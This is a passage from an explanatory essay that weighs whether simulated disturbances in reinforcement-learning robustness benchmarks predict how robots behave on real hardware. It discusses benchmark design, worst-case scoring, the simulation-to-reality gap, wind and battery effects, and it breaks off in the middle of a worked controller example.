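# Whether artificial disturbances in simulators can stand in for real-world robustness in reinforcement learning

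## What robustness benchmarks disturb and what they measure

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A learning program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for their results, and adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. Engineers who apply the method to robots often train the controller in a simulator, a computer model of the machine and its surroundings, where a robot can fall repeatedly without breaking. The real machine then encounters conditions that the simulator left out. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual reason for concern, which is that a controller trained in an idealized environment may fail catastrophically after small changes to that environment. Researchers have therefore built robustness benchmarks, collections of simulated tasks in which noise, pushes, delays and altered physics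 interfere with a controller. The score measures how well the controller copes with these disturbances, but there is dispute over whether it is any guide to how the same controller will perform in a real robot, vehicle or plant.

Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company added a learned component to the walking software of Spot, its four-legged industrial inspection robot. Its engineers ran over a million simulations with randomly varied stairs, terrain and floor friction, and rewarded the controller for following navigation commands without falling or bumping into things. The new controller worked better on average across those simulated worlds. At one customer's plant, however, Spot has to step over the edge of a liquid-containment area where the floor may be wet or greasy. If the buyer learned that the controller keeps nine tenths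 of its reward under simulated sensor noise, they would still not know how well it handles a greasy floor. Before releasing the software to customers, Boston Dynamics tested it in increasingly difficult simulations and then on an in-house fleet that walks for more than 2,000 hours a week.

### The undisturbed problem

*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces every learning problem to three signals that pass between a controller and its environment: states, actions and rewards. For a walking robot, the state might include joint angles, speeds and the tilt of the body, and the action might be a command to each motor. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, links these signals with two functions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the present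 state is assumed to hold everything about the past that matters for the future.

A policy, π, is the trained rule that maps the controller's observations to its actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects over a run. If a task has no natural end, a discount factor below one shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite. Because the dynamics and the choice of actions both involve chance, researchers compare policies by expected return, J(π, P), the average over many runs of policy π in an environment with dynamics P. Nominal conditions are the dynamics P⁰ and rewards r⁰ of the simulator with no disturbance added.

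### One disturbed step

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for disturbing every link in this loop and provides software that implements it. The software started with over sixty tasks, from a driving game to a humanoid with two dexterous hands, and its documentation now lists at least 170. A single time step in the scheme runs as follows, with a robot and numbers chosen only for illustration.

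1. The simulator holds the true state s. The robot leans forward by three degrees.
2. A program replaces s with an altered observation, D_s(s). The policy receives a reading of five degrees.
3. The policy chooses an action a that would suit a five-degree lean.
4. Another program replaces that command with D_a(a), and the motors deliver a tenth less torque than the policy ordered.
5. The simulator computes the next state from the true state and the altered action. It uses dynamics P, which may differ from P⁰ because, say, the floor has become slippery.
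6. The simulator computes the reward, whose rule r may also differ from r⁰. A last program may turn the result into D_r(r) before the learner receives it.

These artificial disturbances affect a policy in different ways. An altered observation doesn't change the physics, so it can hurt performance only through the policy's response to it. Errors in a tilt sensor, for example, would not affect a policy that ignored that sensor. A slippery floor changes the effects of the policy's actions even if every sensor is perfect. A finished policy takes no reward as input, so altering the reward after training would not change its behavior. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, therefore applies reward disturbances only during training and tests the resulting policies under nominal conditions.

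Chen and colleagues also extend the list of what can be disturbed beyond observations, actions, dynamics and rewards. They alter timing, by delaying sensor readings or commands or varying how long the simulator holds each command, and they alter appearance and task layout, by blurring a camera image or moving the goal. Gu and colleagues mention time delays as one reason why observations go wrong, but according to Chen and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, Gu and colleagues' benchmark doesn't test for them. This omission matters to buyers of walking robots, because a balancing robot that reacts late tends to fall.

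### Four kinds of disturbance, and how large

Gu and colleagues sort disturbances into four modes, including random and adversarial disturbance. Random disturbance adds noise, so the altered observation is the true state plus a random draw. The default noise distributions are Gaussian (the bell curve) and uniform between two bounds. Adversarial disturbance uses a program that searches within fixed limits for the change that most reduces the policy's performance. Any algorithm can fill this role. Gu and colleagues tried a large language model, which received the current state and reward and returned a falsified state.

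The remaining two modes alter the environment. Internal dynamic shift changes the robot's own body, for example by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5 in the simulator's units, to represent modelling errors or a malfunction. External disturbance changes the workspace, such as by strengthening the wind, moving a table further away or putting a second robot arm in the way of the first. The experimenter also chooses whether to interfere at every step, once per run or at intervals such as every 50 or 100 steps, and can apply several disturbances at once.

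Severity is the size of the disturbance in its own units. In one set of tests on a simulated two-legged runner, Gu and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15. In another, they drew gravity from between 9.81 and 19.82 m/s², or from Earth's gravity to about twice that. No customer will run a robot under double gravity, so that test can matter to them only as a stand-in for something else, perhaps a heavy load.

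The noise figures are hard to interpret because the runner's observations mix positions with velocities. A standard deviation of 0.1 may be a large error in a joint angle but a trivial one in a fast-changing speed. Chen and colleagues offer a version that scales the noise to the usual spread of each reading. This makes the noise comparable across sensors, but it does not match the noise to the errors of any actual sensor.

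Simple noise remains common. *MSK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling a simulated human body with its muscles, tests robustness with action noise, observation noise and randomized dynamics. It adds Gaussian noise to each command and clips the result to the permitted range of −1 to 1. The noise can therefore only reduce the activation of a muscle that is already fully activated, so even simple noise affects a policy that gives commands near the limits differently from one that gives moderate commands.

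### Disturbing the training or only the test

Gu and colleagues evaluate policies in two settings. In the in-training setting, the disturbance is present during both training and testing. In the post-training setting, it is present only during testing. The same noise can produce very different scores in the two settings. An in-training score measures how well an algorithm learns to cope with a disturbance its designer anticipated. Post-training tests are closer to the situation of a robot that meets something new, although the experimenter still chooses the disturbance.

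A common training method blurs this line. Domain randomization trains a policy across many randomly altered versions of the simulator, as Boston Dynamics did with its stairs and floors, so a later test may fall inside or outside the range that the policy has already seen. Chen and colleagues keep track of this for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid that they simulate. Of their 31 test conditions, two are nominal, six lie inside the training range, eighteen on its boundary and five beyond it. The five are these:

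| What changes | Range in randomized training | Value in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Contact friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mass of the robot's parts | 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal | 1.5 times nominal |
| Centre of mass, front to back | up to 0.1 m either way | 0.15 m forward |
| Noise in motor torque | 10% of the motor's limit | 20% |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 20 to 60 ms | 80 ms |

Each of the five disturbances in the table is a slightly stronger version of one the randomized policies trained on, so none is a new kind of disturbance for them. The comparison between training methods is also uneven, because two of the five algorithms trained only under nominal conditions, and all five disturbances are new to them.

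### Average performance and the worst case

Robustness is how much of its performance a policy keeps when conditions depart from nominal, and it is always relative to some stated range of departures. In the theory of robust reinforcement learning that range is the uncertainty set, U, the collection of environments in which the policy ought to do well. The robust objective is

max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π, P) ].

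The max-min objective selects the policy whose lowest expected return across the environments in U is highest. Domain randomization instead maximizes the average of J(π, P) over environments drawn at random from U. Gu and colleagues also use an expectation as the objective for their own benchmark. They define it as the expected return in whatever disturbed environment the policy faces, without taking a minimum over environments.

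Average and worst-case returns can favour different policies. In a made-up example, policy A earns returns of 100 on concrete, 95 on gravel and 20 on ice, and policy B earns 75, 70 and 65. If the three floors are equally common, A has the higher average, about 72 to 70, but B has the better worst case, 65 to 20. A buyer whose robot carries chemicals will prefer B, but one whose robot crosses ice once a year and can be picked up afterwards may well prefer A.

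The same reversal appears in real benchmark scores. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) defines uncertainty sets for simulated robots. For a two-legged walker, friction ranges from 0.1 to 4.0 (nominally 0.7), torso mass from 0.1 to 5.0 (nominally 3.53) and thigh mass from 0.1 to 6.0 (nominally 3.93). The study tested each policy on an evenly spaced grid of such values and recorded its lowest and average scores. Across five robots, a method that trains against an adversary had the best worst-case score, and domain randomization had the best average. A second adversarial method beat ordinary training in the worst case but lost to it on average. Scores varied so much between training runs that some of these gaps are uncertain, but which method is "most robust" clearly depends on which score is used.

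Random noise is a poor way to look for a worst case. Under Gaussian noise, harmful combinations, such as a misread tilt at the moment the foot slips, are rare and barely affect the average score. Gaussian noise also has no maximum, so a worst-case test has to impose its own limit. An adversary searches for the harmful combinations, but a weak one will miss some, and the score then overstates the policy's robustness. Much also depends on how freely the adversary may act. Zouitine and colleagues distinguish an adversary that fixes the physics once, before the run, from one that picks new physics at every step after seeing the robot's move. The two lead to the same result if the choice in one situation doesn't constrain the choice in any other. Friction and mass don't meet that condition, because a thigh that is heavy now will still be heavy at the next step. A policy trained against the freer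 adversary may therefore be learning to handle conditions that cannot occur.

Any worst-case guarantee also holds only within the uncertainty set, so the set's origin matters. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the set as all plausible dynamics, for instance those consistent with past observations. Under that description, the set depends on what someone has measured and what remains unknown. Zouitine and colleagues took their set from the experiments in earlier papers on robust algorithms. That is a sensible way to make algorithms comparable, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular robot's friction will fall inside the range, or that friction is what will go wrong.

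### Three claims that a score may have to support

If policy A scores higher than policy B on such a benchmark, people may use the result to support any of three claims, each of which needs very different evidence.

The simulator claim is that method A does better than method B in this simulator, under these disturbances at these severities. The experiment tests this claim directly, so the possible errors are mostly statistical, and more training runs and test episodes can reduce them. Chen and colleagues, for example, train each method five times in their main comparison and test every resulting policy for 20 episodes per condition.

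The hardware claim, that A will also do better than B on the real machine, depends partly on the simulator itself. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real systems, from the performance gap, the difference between one policy's expected return in each. A large performance gap need not change the ranking. If both policies lose a third of their return on the real robot, A still does better. The ranking reverses if A loses enough more than B, for instance because A's high score depends on a quirk of the simulated floor.

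The safety claim, that A will be safe enough in use, is absolute rather than comparative. Supporting it requires an absolute figure (such as falls per thousand hours), a limit that someone is prepared to defend, and an estimate of how often the robot will meet each deployment disturbance, meaning any departure from nominal conditions in real use, foreseen or not. Benchmarks rarely report such figures. Chen and colleagues put their main results on a scale where, for a one-legged hopping robot, 0 is the return of random actions and 100 that of an expert policy. A score of 80 could belong to a robot that always hops a little slowly or to one that usually hops perfectly and sometimes crashes. Success rates can also hide unsafe behavior. When Chen and colleagues had a simulated arm open a drawer under altered physics, two methods both succeeded 99.6% of the time, but one kept within its limit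 for strain on the joints in 84% of episodes and the other in none. They concluded that higher performance is no evidence that a method is ready for use outside the simulator.

These benchmarks are built with real machines in mind. The project page for *Robust Gymnasium* presents the software as a way to test and refine algorithms before deploying them in the real world. The simulator claim cannot support that use. The dispute is over the other two claims: whether a policy's performance under artificial disturbances predicts how it will rank on hardware, and whether that performance can count towards a judgement that the machine is safe to use.

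## The case that simulated disturbances are the closest general proxy

A person can rely on a robustness benchmark without believing that its disturbances look much like real ones. People usually accept simulated disturbances as a proxy, a stand-in for a measurement that is hard to take, because most of them have nothing better. Benchmark papers contain parts of this argument and leave the rest implicit. Gu and colleagues, for example, complain that researchers often evaluate each robust method in its own narrow environment, and they want a benchmark to cover many tasks and several stages of the control loop. The full argument below is a reconstruction.

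1. Nobody can repeat a real disturbance on demand, so two policies rarely face the same one.
2. Causing a real disturbance on purpose is expensive or dangerous.
3. A result from one machine at one site is weak evidence about other machines and sites.
4. Every disturbance has to act through sensing, actuation, the dynamics, the reward or the timing of the control loop.
5. In a simulator, an experimenter can disturb all five, as often and as severely as needed.
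6. A broad set of simulated disturbances is therefore the closest general proxy for robustness in real use.

### Repetition, cost and generality

A simulator can apply the same friction to two policies at the same step. Spot's customer could not do this with a greasy floor, because nobody can lay down the same film of grease twice and the first robot to cross it would change it for the second. Even ordinary conditions are hard to repeat on hardware. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) points out that before each trial of a robot arm, someone has to reset the scene by hand and control where every object starts.

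Other disturbances are much easier to repeat. An engineer can add the same noise to a real robot's sensor readings, delay its motor commands by 40 ms or bolt a 5 kg weight to it in every trial. Even when no two trials are alike, an experimenter can compare two policies fairly by running enough trials in random order, much as doctors compare two drugs on patients who all differ.

Running this many trials on a real robot would take a long time, though. In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues tested each policy for a one-legged hopping robot under 24 disturbed conditions, with 20 episodes per condition, or 480 episodes in total. If each episode took two minutes on a real hopper, including the reset, testing one policy would take 16 hours. The comparison includes eight methods that learn by interacting with the simulator, each of which produced five policies, so testing all 40 policies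 on one robot would take 640 hours. Eight of the 24 conditions also change gravity, which a laboratory can only imitate, for instance by supporting part of the robot's weight with a cable.

For a university group, 640 hours plus repairs is a serious obstacle, but Boston Dynamics' test fleet walks that much in a little over two days. The time and repairs that real trials require therefore support the proxy argument much more for some groups than for others. Danger is a more general obstacle. The project page of Gu and colleagues lists healthcare and autonomous vehicles among its high-stakes applications, and testing how a car's controller copes with failing brakes around pedestrians is unacceptable at any budget.

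A test on a simulated hopper also covers only one machine at one imaginary site, and benchmark results change from one simulated machine to the next. Chen and colleagues found that methods able to reuse old experience generally did better on walking and running tasks, while methods that learn only from recent trials did better in a maze and a car-racing game. In tests by Zouitine and colleagues, the adversarial method with the best overall worst-case score came first on only four of the five robots. On the fifth, a two-legged runner, domain randomization was slightly ahead, though the difference was within the noise.

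A defender can reply that simulated machines are easy to create, so a benchmark can average results over dozens of them. The average is general in the sense that it describes how a training method typically performs. But it can still poorly predict how the method will perform on any one machine, and a buyer usually has one machine in mind.

### Five ways in

The claim that every disturbance must act through one of five channels is nearly true by definition, because together the channels make up the whole control loop. For example, a scratched lens acts through sensing, a worn gearbox through actuation, grease through the dynamics, and an overloaded computer through timing.

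Most benchmarks disturb only some of the channels. The Real-World RL Suite, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released in 2020, was an early attempt at broad coverage and included practical problems such as delays and stuck sensors. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) disturbed only observations, to compare many attacks and defences. Chen and colleagues compared the coverage of these benchmarks with that of their own, counting a channel only if the published experiments had disturbed it.

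| Benchmark | Observations, actions, dynamics and rewards | Delays | Several disturbances at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL Suite | three of the four | yes | yes |
| Zouitine and colleagues | two of the four | no | partly |
| Gu and colleagues | all four | no | yes |
| Mohan and colleagues | one of the four | no | no |
| Chen and colleagues | all four | yes | yes |

A benchmark can include every type of disturbance without applying each one to every task. Gu and colleagues note that some of their tasks support only certain types.

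The gaps matter because a narrow test can make a policy look more robust than it is. Mohan and colleagues ran 192 combinations of attack and defence on a lunar-lander game and a simulated highway. Their attacks calculate which small change to a reading would most disturb the policy's decision, and their defences clean up the reading before the policy receives it. Some defences lowered the score more than the attacks did. One consistently strong defence averaged each reading with the two before it. When a quantity is changing steadily, that average is one step out of date. The lag evidently did little harm in both simulations, but it might matter a good deal to a balancing robot that already reacts late. A benchmark without delays cannot test this.

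In another example, Zouitine and colleagues trained a policy while an adversary tampered with its commands, then tested it under altered friction and mass. Its worst-case score was lower than that of ordinary training on all five robots, although on some the gap was smaller than the variation between training runs.

Disturbances can also change how algorithms rank. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) compared DreamerV3 and STORM, two algorithms that learn a predictive model of their environment and use it to choose actions. In the standard version of the video game Breakout, DreamerV3 scored about 61 and STORM about 24, but STORM held up better under corrupted actions, random events or a partly hidden screen. These results are shaky, because each algorithm had only three training runs and DreamerV3's scores varied very widely. But they fit the paper's warning that robustness to one kind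 of randomness does not guarantee robustness to another.

All of this supports the defender's view that a benchmark meant to stand in for deployment should disturb as many parts of the loop as possible.

### What broad testing has found

Gu and colleagues added noise to the two-legged runner's observations or commands. The performance of PPO and SAC, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the policy had trained without noise.

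The pattern of the disturbance mattered as well as its size. On a simulated four-legged robot, false observations chosen by a language model hurt PPO more than uniform random noise did, and disturbing the observations more often did more damage. However, one method designed for safe learning performed better when trained with noise than without it, and Gu and colleagues suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance may improve learning.

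Chen and colleagues then ran the same tests on a much larger group of methods. Their software, RobustRLlib, contains 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones, which they evaluated under 273 disturbance settings. The main comparison uses 14 of the robust algorithms, the six standard ones and 220 of the settings, across walking, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. For each task and type of disturbance, they sorted the settings into four levels by how far they were from normal. For the hopper's gravity, the mildest level is 10% above or below normal and the harshest is 40%.

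Scores for both the robust and the standard methods fell as the disturbances grew. The robust methods stayed ahead throughout, but their lead shrank by about half, from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the harshest, where a user would need it most. On this scale, 0 is typically random behavior and 100 is roughly expert performance.

Part of the lead comes from something other than robustness. Most robust methods are additions to a standard algorithm, and some are additions to an unusually good one. Chen and colleagues checked this by comparing methods both with the average of all six standard algorithms and, where possible, with the particular algorithm that each one extends:

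- Three methods that train on futures generated by a learned model beat the standard average by 9.8 points. They beat the algorithm they extend by only 2.5, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 4.9.
- Methods that alter the simulator during training beat the standard average by 9.6 points and their own base algorithms by 6.6, so much more of their lead seems to come from the robust training itself.

Unequal training may account for some of the rest. Two methods that train against an observation adversary had about five million training steps, compared with two million for the standard algorithm they extend, because Chen and colleagues kept the settings from the original work. The domain-randomized policies for the walking and running robots also trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times nominal, and the mildest tests of those robots use exactly 0.9 and 1.1.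 This overlap affects only one of the fourteen methods, so it can explain only a little of the 10.3-point lead.

A count of the published list shows that 212 of the 220 settings change the physics by altering gravity, the robot's body, the strength of its motors or engine, friction, or wind. The other eight alter commands. None adds sensor noise or a delay, which Chen and colleagues tested in a separate set of 44 settings that all use the hopper. The headline result of the broadest benchmark in the table is therefore mostly about one channel, the dynamics.

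This result also comes entirely from simulators, as do those of the other benchmarks, including the Real-World RL Suite. Chen and colleagues used logs from a real robot to see where its delay and command noise fell on their scale, but they did not run any of the policies on the robot. Any claim about hardware therefore depends on the numbered argument.

### Closest and close enough

Even if every premise were true, the argument would show only that simulated disturbances are closer to real ones than other general proxies are. They could still be too different from real disturbances to support a decision about a real robot. Similarly, the nearest weather station to a mountain hut may be in a valley 80 km away, and a careful climber would want to know how often the hut has storms when the valley is calm.

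The list of five channels through which a disturbance can reach a controller doesn't show how large real disturbances are, how they develop over time or which ones occur together.

The most obvious gap is in the size of the disturbances. For one of their combined tests, Chen and colleagues took the disturbance ranges for a simulated pushing arm from an earlier study of transfer from simulation to reality. Part masses vary from 0.03 to 32 times nominal, and joint damping from 0.02 to 1,800 times. A policy could fail that test and still work on every arm a factory is likely to build, or pass a gentler test and fail on the first real arm with a sticky joint. Both tests would count as covering the dynamics channel, since both disturb the dynamics.

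How a disturbance changes over time can matter just as much. If a tilt sensor's error has a standard deviation of 2 degrees and is independent from one step to the next, a controller that averages 100 readings of a steady tilt reduces the error to about 0.2 degrees, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. But if a knock has left the sensor 2 degrees out of line, the average is still off by 2 degrees. RobustRLlib can simulate a lasting offset like this, but the five observation settings in the hopper tests are three kinds of random noise, redrawn at each step, and two strengths of adversarial attack. A policy could therefore do well on all the random settings by averaging and still have no defense against a lasting offset.

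Real disturbances also tend to share causes. On a cold morning, the lubricant in a robot's joints thickens, its battery delivers less power and the ground may be icy. If each of these happens on 5% of days, all three would coincide on about one day in 8,000 if they were independent, but could coincide on one day in 20 if cold weather causes them all. In the second case, a benchmark that samples each disturbance independently would make the dangerous combination look about 400 times rarer than it is.

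When Chen and colleagues applied several groups of disturbances together, the strongest robust method trained by interaction and the strongest trained from recorded data both fell below half of their undisturbed scores, a larger drop than any single group caused. Testing every combination is impractical, because ten disturbances, each either absent or present at one of four levels, can be combined in 5¹⁰ ways, or nearly ten million. Researchers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and the proxy argument gives them no basis for choosing.

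A defender might answer that a method that does well across a broad range of disturbance sizes, patterns and combinations will probably do well under the real ones, whatever they are. That may be right, but it is an additional claim about how robustness generalizes and needs separate evidence.

### What else is available

The argument also depends on the alternatives being worse or unavailable. The most direct alternative is a shared hardware testbed, a set of real robots that different groups can use to evaluate their policies. Mahmood and colleagues were already benchmarking reinforcement learning algorithms on real robots in 2018. The more recent RoboArena project spreads evaluation across several laboratories, which compare policies on their own robots.

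A testbed is expensive because it needs robots, operators and repairs, and its results apply most directly to the kinds of robot it contains. But it includes real friction, delays and wear without anyone having to model them, and it can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. It provides good evidence about ordinary real conditions but is less useful for rare events, and testing severe disturbances requires an experimenter who is willing to cause them. For example, a robot on a clean laboratory floor may never encounter grease unless someone puts it there.

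Another option is to record disturbances in the field and replay them in a simulator. An operator might log a robot's network delays and sensor errors, or the wind gusts at its site. The recorded disturbances have realistic sizes and timing, and they preserve combinations that occurred together. Replaying them takes little effort, but a new machine has no logs, and existing logs include only disturbances that have already occurred.

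Replay also works only for disturbances that don't depend on what the controller does, such as gusts of wind. A slip depends on where the old policy put the robot's foot and how much force it applied. A new policy might have stepped elsewhere, or stepped in the same place and slipped further. To replay the slip properly, the simulator needs the friction of the floor, which the log may not contain.

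Wang and colleagues instead train a simulator on real video. Their model receives recent camera images and robot commands and predicts the next image. A policy responds to that image with another command, and the loop repeats without a robot. This loop can run for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card. Their real tasks for a two-armed robot include routing a rope and sweeping up a pile of objects, both of which are laborious to describe in equations. They report a strong correlation between policies' performance in the model and on the robot. The policies learned from recorded demonstrations rather than from reward, so this is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

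Most of the effort in building a learned simulator goes into collecting video and commands from the robot. The method is general because it needs nothing else, so a laboratory with a different robot could repeat it. However, each resulting model covers only the robots, objects and situations in its recordings.

That makes it an awkward tool for testing robustness. An experimenter can change the starting scene, alter the policy's commands or blur the predicted images, but can't simply double the friction or mass, because the model has no separate number for either. If the recordings contain no wet surfaces, there is little reason to trust the model's prediction of how an object slides on one. Wang and colleagues mention evaluation systems built on large general-purpose video models, which can also simulate unfamiliar scenarios, but say these are often closed to outside researchers. For now,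 learned simulators are more promising as a substitute for ordinary real trials than as a source of rare disturbances.

Whether simulated disturbances are the closest proxy available therefore depends on who needs one. A researcher comparing two training methods without a particular machine in mind has no logs to replay and no robot to film. For that researcher the argument largely succeeds, although it supports only a modest conclusion about which method is worth trying first. A company that already owns the robot, by contrast, can record what goes wrong in daily use, apply delays and extra loads to the machine itself, and wet the floor of its test site before the robot reaches a customer's plant.

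## The case that a simulated disturbance proves nothing until checked

A sceptic can argue that robustness scores from a simulator are not evidence about a real machine until somebody has compared them with results on hardware, even though simulation is cheap, repeatable and safe. Similarly, a new blood test may be cheap and painless, but doctors still need to know whether the people who test positive have the disease.

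Suspicion alone is a weak argument, since anyone can raise it against any test. The sceptic has to show that artificial disturbances differ from those in deployment, and that the differences can change which of two policies performs better. The second claim is harder to show and takes a little algebra.

### The simulator is wrong before anyone disturbs it

A benchmark adds its disturbances to a simulator that already differs from the real machine. Aljalbout and colleagues trace this reality gap to four parts of a robotic system. In the dynamics, simulators usually treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, simplify contact, and leave out the battery, wear and heat. In sensing, they omit many of the faults of real instruments, such as the slow drift of a motion sensor. In actuation, most assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque at once, whereas real motors lag and real gears have play.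 In the design of the whole system, messages between a real robot's computers can arrive late or get lost, and many real robots have safety mechanisms, such as virtual walls, that their simulated versions lack. Some policies do well in simulation by exploiting such errors.

The survey defines the dynamics part of the gap as an average:

G = average over real (s, a) of D( P_sim(· | s, a), P_real(· | s, a) )

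For each state s and action a, the formula compares the simulator's distribution of next states with the real one, and D is some measure of how far apart the two are. The average covers the states and actions that occur on the real system, which depend on the policy in control. A drone that flies gently rarely draws enough current to pull down its battery voltage, so a simulator without a battery may be nearly right for it and badly wrong for a racing drone. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the policy, which makes it harder to compare two policies in one simulator.

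Aljalbout and colleagues don't fully agree with the sceptic, however. They point out that a policy can transfer to hardware without a perfect match between simulator and reality, if it is robust to the remaining differences. The sceptic asks whether a benchmark's disturbances measure that kind of robustness.

### How real disturbances differ from programmed ones

Simulators typically ignore random effects such as changes in the ground surface, or reduce them to simple Gaussian noise, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. They say the same of sensor errors, which in reality are often non-Gaussian, persist from one moment to the next and depend on what the robot is doing. Benchmarks share some of this simplicity, for example in the default noise used by Gu and colleagues, although two of their robot-arm tasks link separate changes. In one, the distance to a door and the height of its handle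 vary together.

Wind shows why persistence matters. Aircraft engineers often represent a gust as a smooth hump, in which the wind speed rises from zero to a peak w_max and falls back to zero over a distance d:

w(s) = (w_max / 2) × [1 − cos(2πs / d)]

*Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) applies this shape to small four-rotor drones, with gusts roughly one to ten rotor diameters long. If the rotors are 10 cm across, the longest gust is 1 m. A drone flying at 3 m/s crosses it in a third of a second. In that time, a controller that acts 50 times a second makes about 17 decisions, and the wind pushes the same way throughout. Seventeen independent pushes of the same typical size would partly cancel and add up to only about four pushes' worth, because the typical total of independent pushes grows with the square root of their number.

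Wind gusts are correlated in space as well as time. A long gust reaches all four rotors almost evenly and pushes the whole drone, while a short one may hit one side first and tip it. The Dryden and von Kármán models are more realistic than independent noise because the random wind they generate persists from moment to moment. But both are Gaussian with fixed statistics, and they contain no coherent structures, such as the swirling air behind a building.

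Real wind also produces extreme changes far more often than a Gaussian model predicts. In *The Turbulent Nature of the Atmospheric Boundary Layer*, Wächter, Heißelmann and colleagues (2012) compared measured three-second changes in wind speed with a Gaussian distribution of the same standard deviation. For a change of seven standard deviations, the Gaussian underestimated the probability by a factor of ten million. At that rate, an event that the Gaussian predicts once in 1,250 years happens about once an hour. *On the statistics of wind gusts* reports the same fat tails and identifies them with strong gusts. A policy that handles changes of up to six standard deviations but crashes on larger ones would almost certainly pass a benchmark with Gaussian gusts, yet it could crash on its first day outdoors.

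Part of the explanation is that wind alternates between calm and gusty spells. According to Wächter and colleagues, the fluctuations around the mean speed seem to be Gaussian within a single ten-minute spell. Their spread differs from one spell to the next, so pooling the spells makes extreme values much more common. A benchmark could easily imitate some of this by drawing a new noise level for each run.

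A simulated disturbance needs a sensible range of noise levels, but researchers often set severity by convention. Gu and colleagues, for example, chose round numbers. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) limits its simulated attacks to "the commonly adopted values" for each robot. Shared values let readers compare papers, but they have no connection to any particular machine.

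A drone battery shows how far a conventional disturbance range can be from a measured one. *L1Quad* (2023) lists a typical lithium-polymer cell at 4.2 V when full and 3.2 V at its lowest healthy level, with thrust proportional to the square of the voltage when the motor command is constant. Draining the battery to that level would therefore reduce thrust by about 42%, since (3.2/4.2)² is 0.58. A test that varies motor strength by 10% either way, as Chen and colleagues did in their mildest tests of walking robots, would cover the battery only down to about 4.0 V, or the first fifth of that voltage range. In a hovering experiment with a half-kilogram load, the drone without adaptive compensation steadily lost height.

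A drone's battery also causes slow drift, which depends on how the drone flies. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren, 2026) explains that the available thrust falls as the battery discharges and drops further whenever the motors work hard. A manoeuvre that is easy early in a flight can be difficult near the end. Some benchmarks include simpler forms of drift. In one test by Barsainyan and colleagues, the video game Breakout runs normally for 300 steps and then part of the screen disappears.

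Benchmarks can represent gradual wear fairly simply. A gearbox that loosens over a year hardly changes during a ten-minute run, so an experimenter can use a few fixed settings, from new to worn out. Drift within a run is harder to represent because the policy has to adapt as it goes.

Disturbances can also make each other worse. When a gust hits a drone late in its flight, the drone needs more thrust to hold its position. The extra load lowers the battery voltage, which limits the thrust available. If the correction then requires more than full power from one motor, the firmware on Sánchez Roncero and colleagues' drone reduces all four motors by the excess, which keeps the drone closer to the right angle but with less lift. A benchmark that added a gust and a weak battery to the same run but drew them independently would miss much of this danger, because the gust would have no effect on the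 battery.

With contact between objects, the simulator may not have the right variable to disturb. Aljalbout and colleagues note that real materials deform under pressure, that friction varies with sliding speed, and that objects can stick, slip and separate, while simulators typically reduce all this to point contacts and simplified friction. *Let's Push Things Forward* (2019), a survey of how robots push objects, describes how researchers made more than a million measurements while varying the surface, the object's shape, and the position, direction, speed and acceleration of the push. They used the measurements to study how much friction varies and to test the usual modelling assumptions. If friction depends on speed, a robot that pushes slowly and one that pushes quickly will meet different friction on the same table, and a benchmark that changes a single friction coefficient can't represent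 both.

People are even harder to simulate. Simulated people usually follow preset paths with a few basic reactions to the robot. In a real corridor, a worker might step aside for a robot that walks steadily but stop in front of one that hesitates. Adding randomness to the simulated worker's path would not capture this, because the robot's cautious policy causes the obstruction.

Other disturbances come from parts of the real system that the simulator leaves out. For instance, if a robot loses contact with its control computer for too long, a protective mechanism may bring it slowly to a halt. No setting of noise or friction in the simulator reproduces this, and a policy trained without the mechanism might keep ordering the legs to walk while the mechanism slows them down.

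### Two controllers and one size of noise

None of these differences would matter much if the better policy in the simulator always remained the better policy on the machine. A small made-up example shows that it need not. Let x be an error that a controller tries to keep near zero, such as a drone's distance to one side of its path. At each step it changes as follows:

x(t+1) = 0.3x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

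Without a correction or disturbance, the error shrinks to 30% of its previous size at each step. The controller adds a correction u, and the world adds a disturbance w with mean zero and standard deviation s.

Controller A does nothing, so u(t) = 0. Controller B cancels the previous disturbance, so u(t) = −w(t−1). B can calculate that disturbance without a wind gauge, using the last two measured errors and its own last correction, as w(t−1) = x(t) − 0.3x(t−1) − u(t−1).

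Under either controller, the equation becomes x(t+1) = 0.3x(t) + d(t), where d is whatever disturbance remains after the correction. For A, d(t) is w(t). For B, it is w(t) − w(t−1). Let V be the variance of x once the system has settled down, D the variance of d, and C the covariance of x(t) with d(t), which measures how far the two move together. Taking the variance of both sides gives:

V = 0.09V + D + 0.6C, so V = (D + 0.6C) / 0.91

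Suppose first that each disturbance is independent of the ones before it.

- For A, D is s². C is zero, because the new disturbance has nothing to do with the present error. V is therefore s²/0.91, or 1.10s², and the standard deviation of x is 1.05s.
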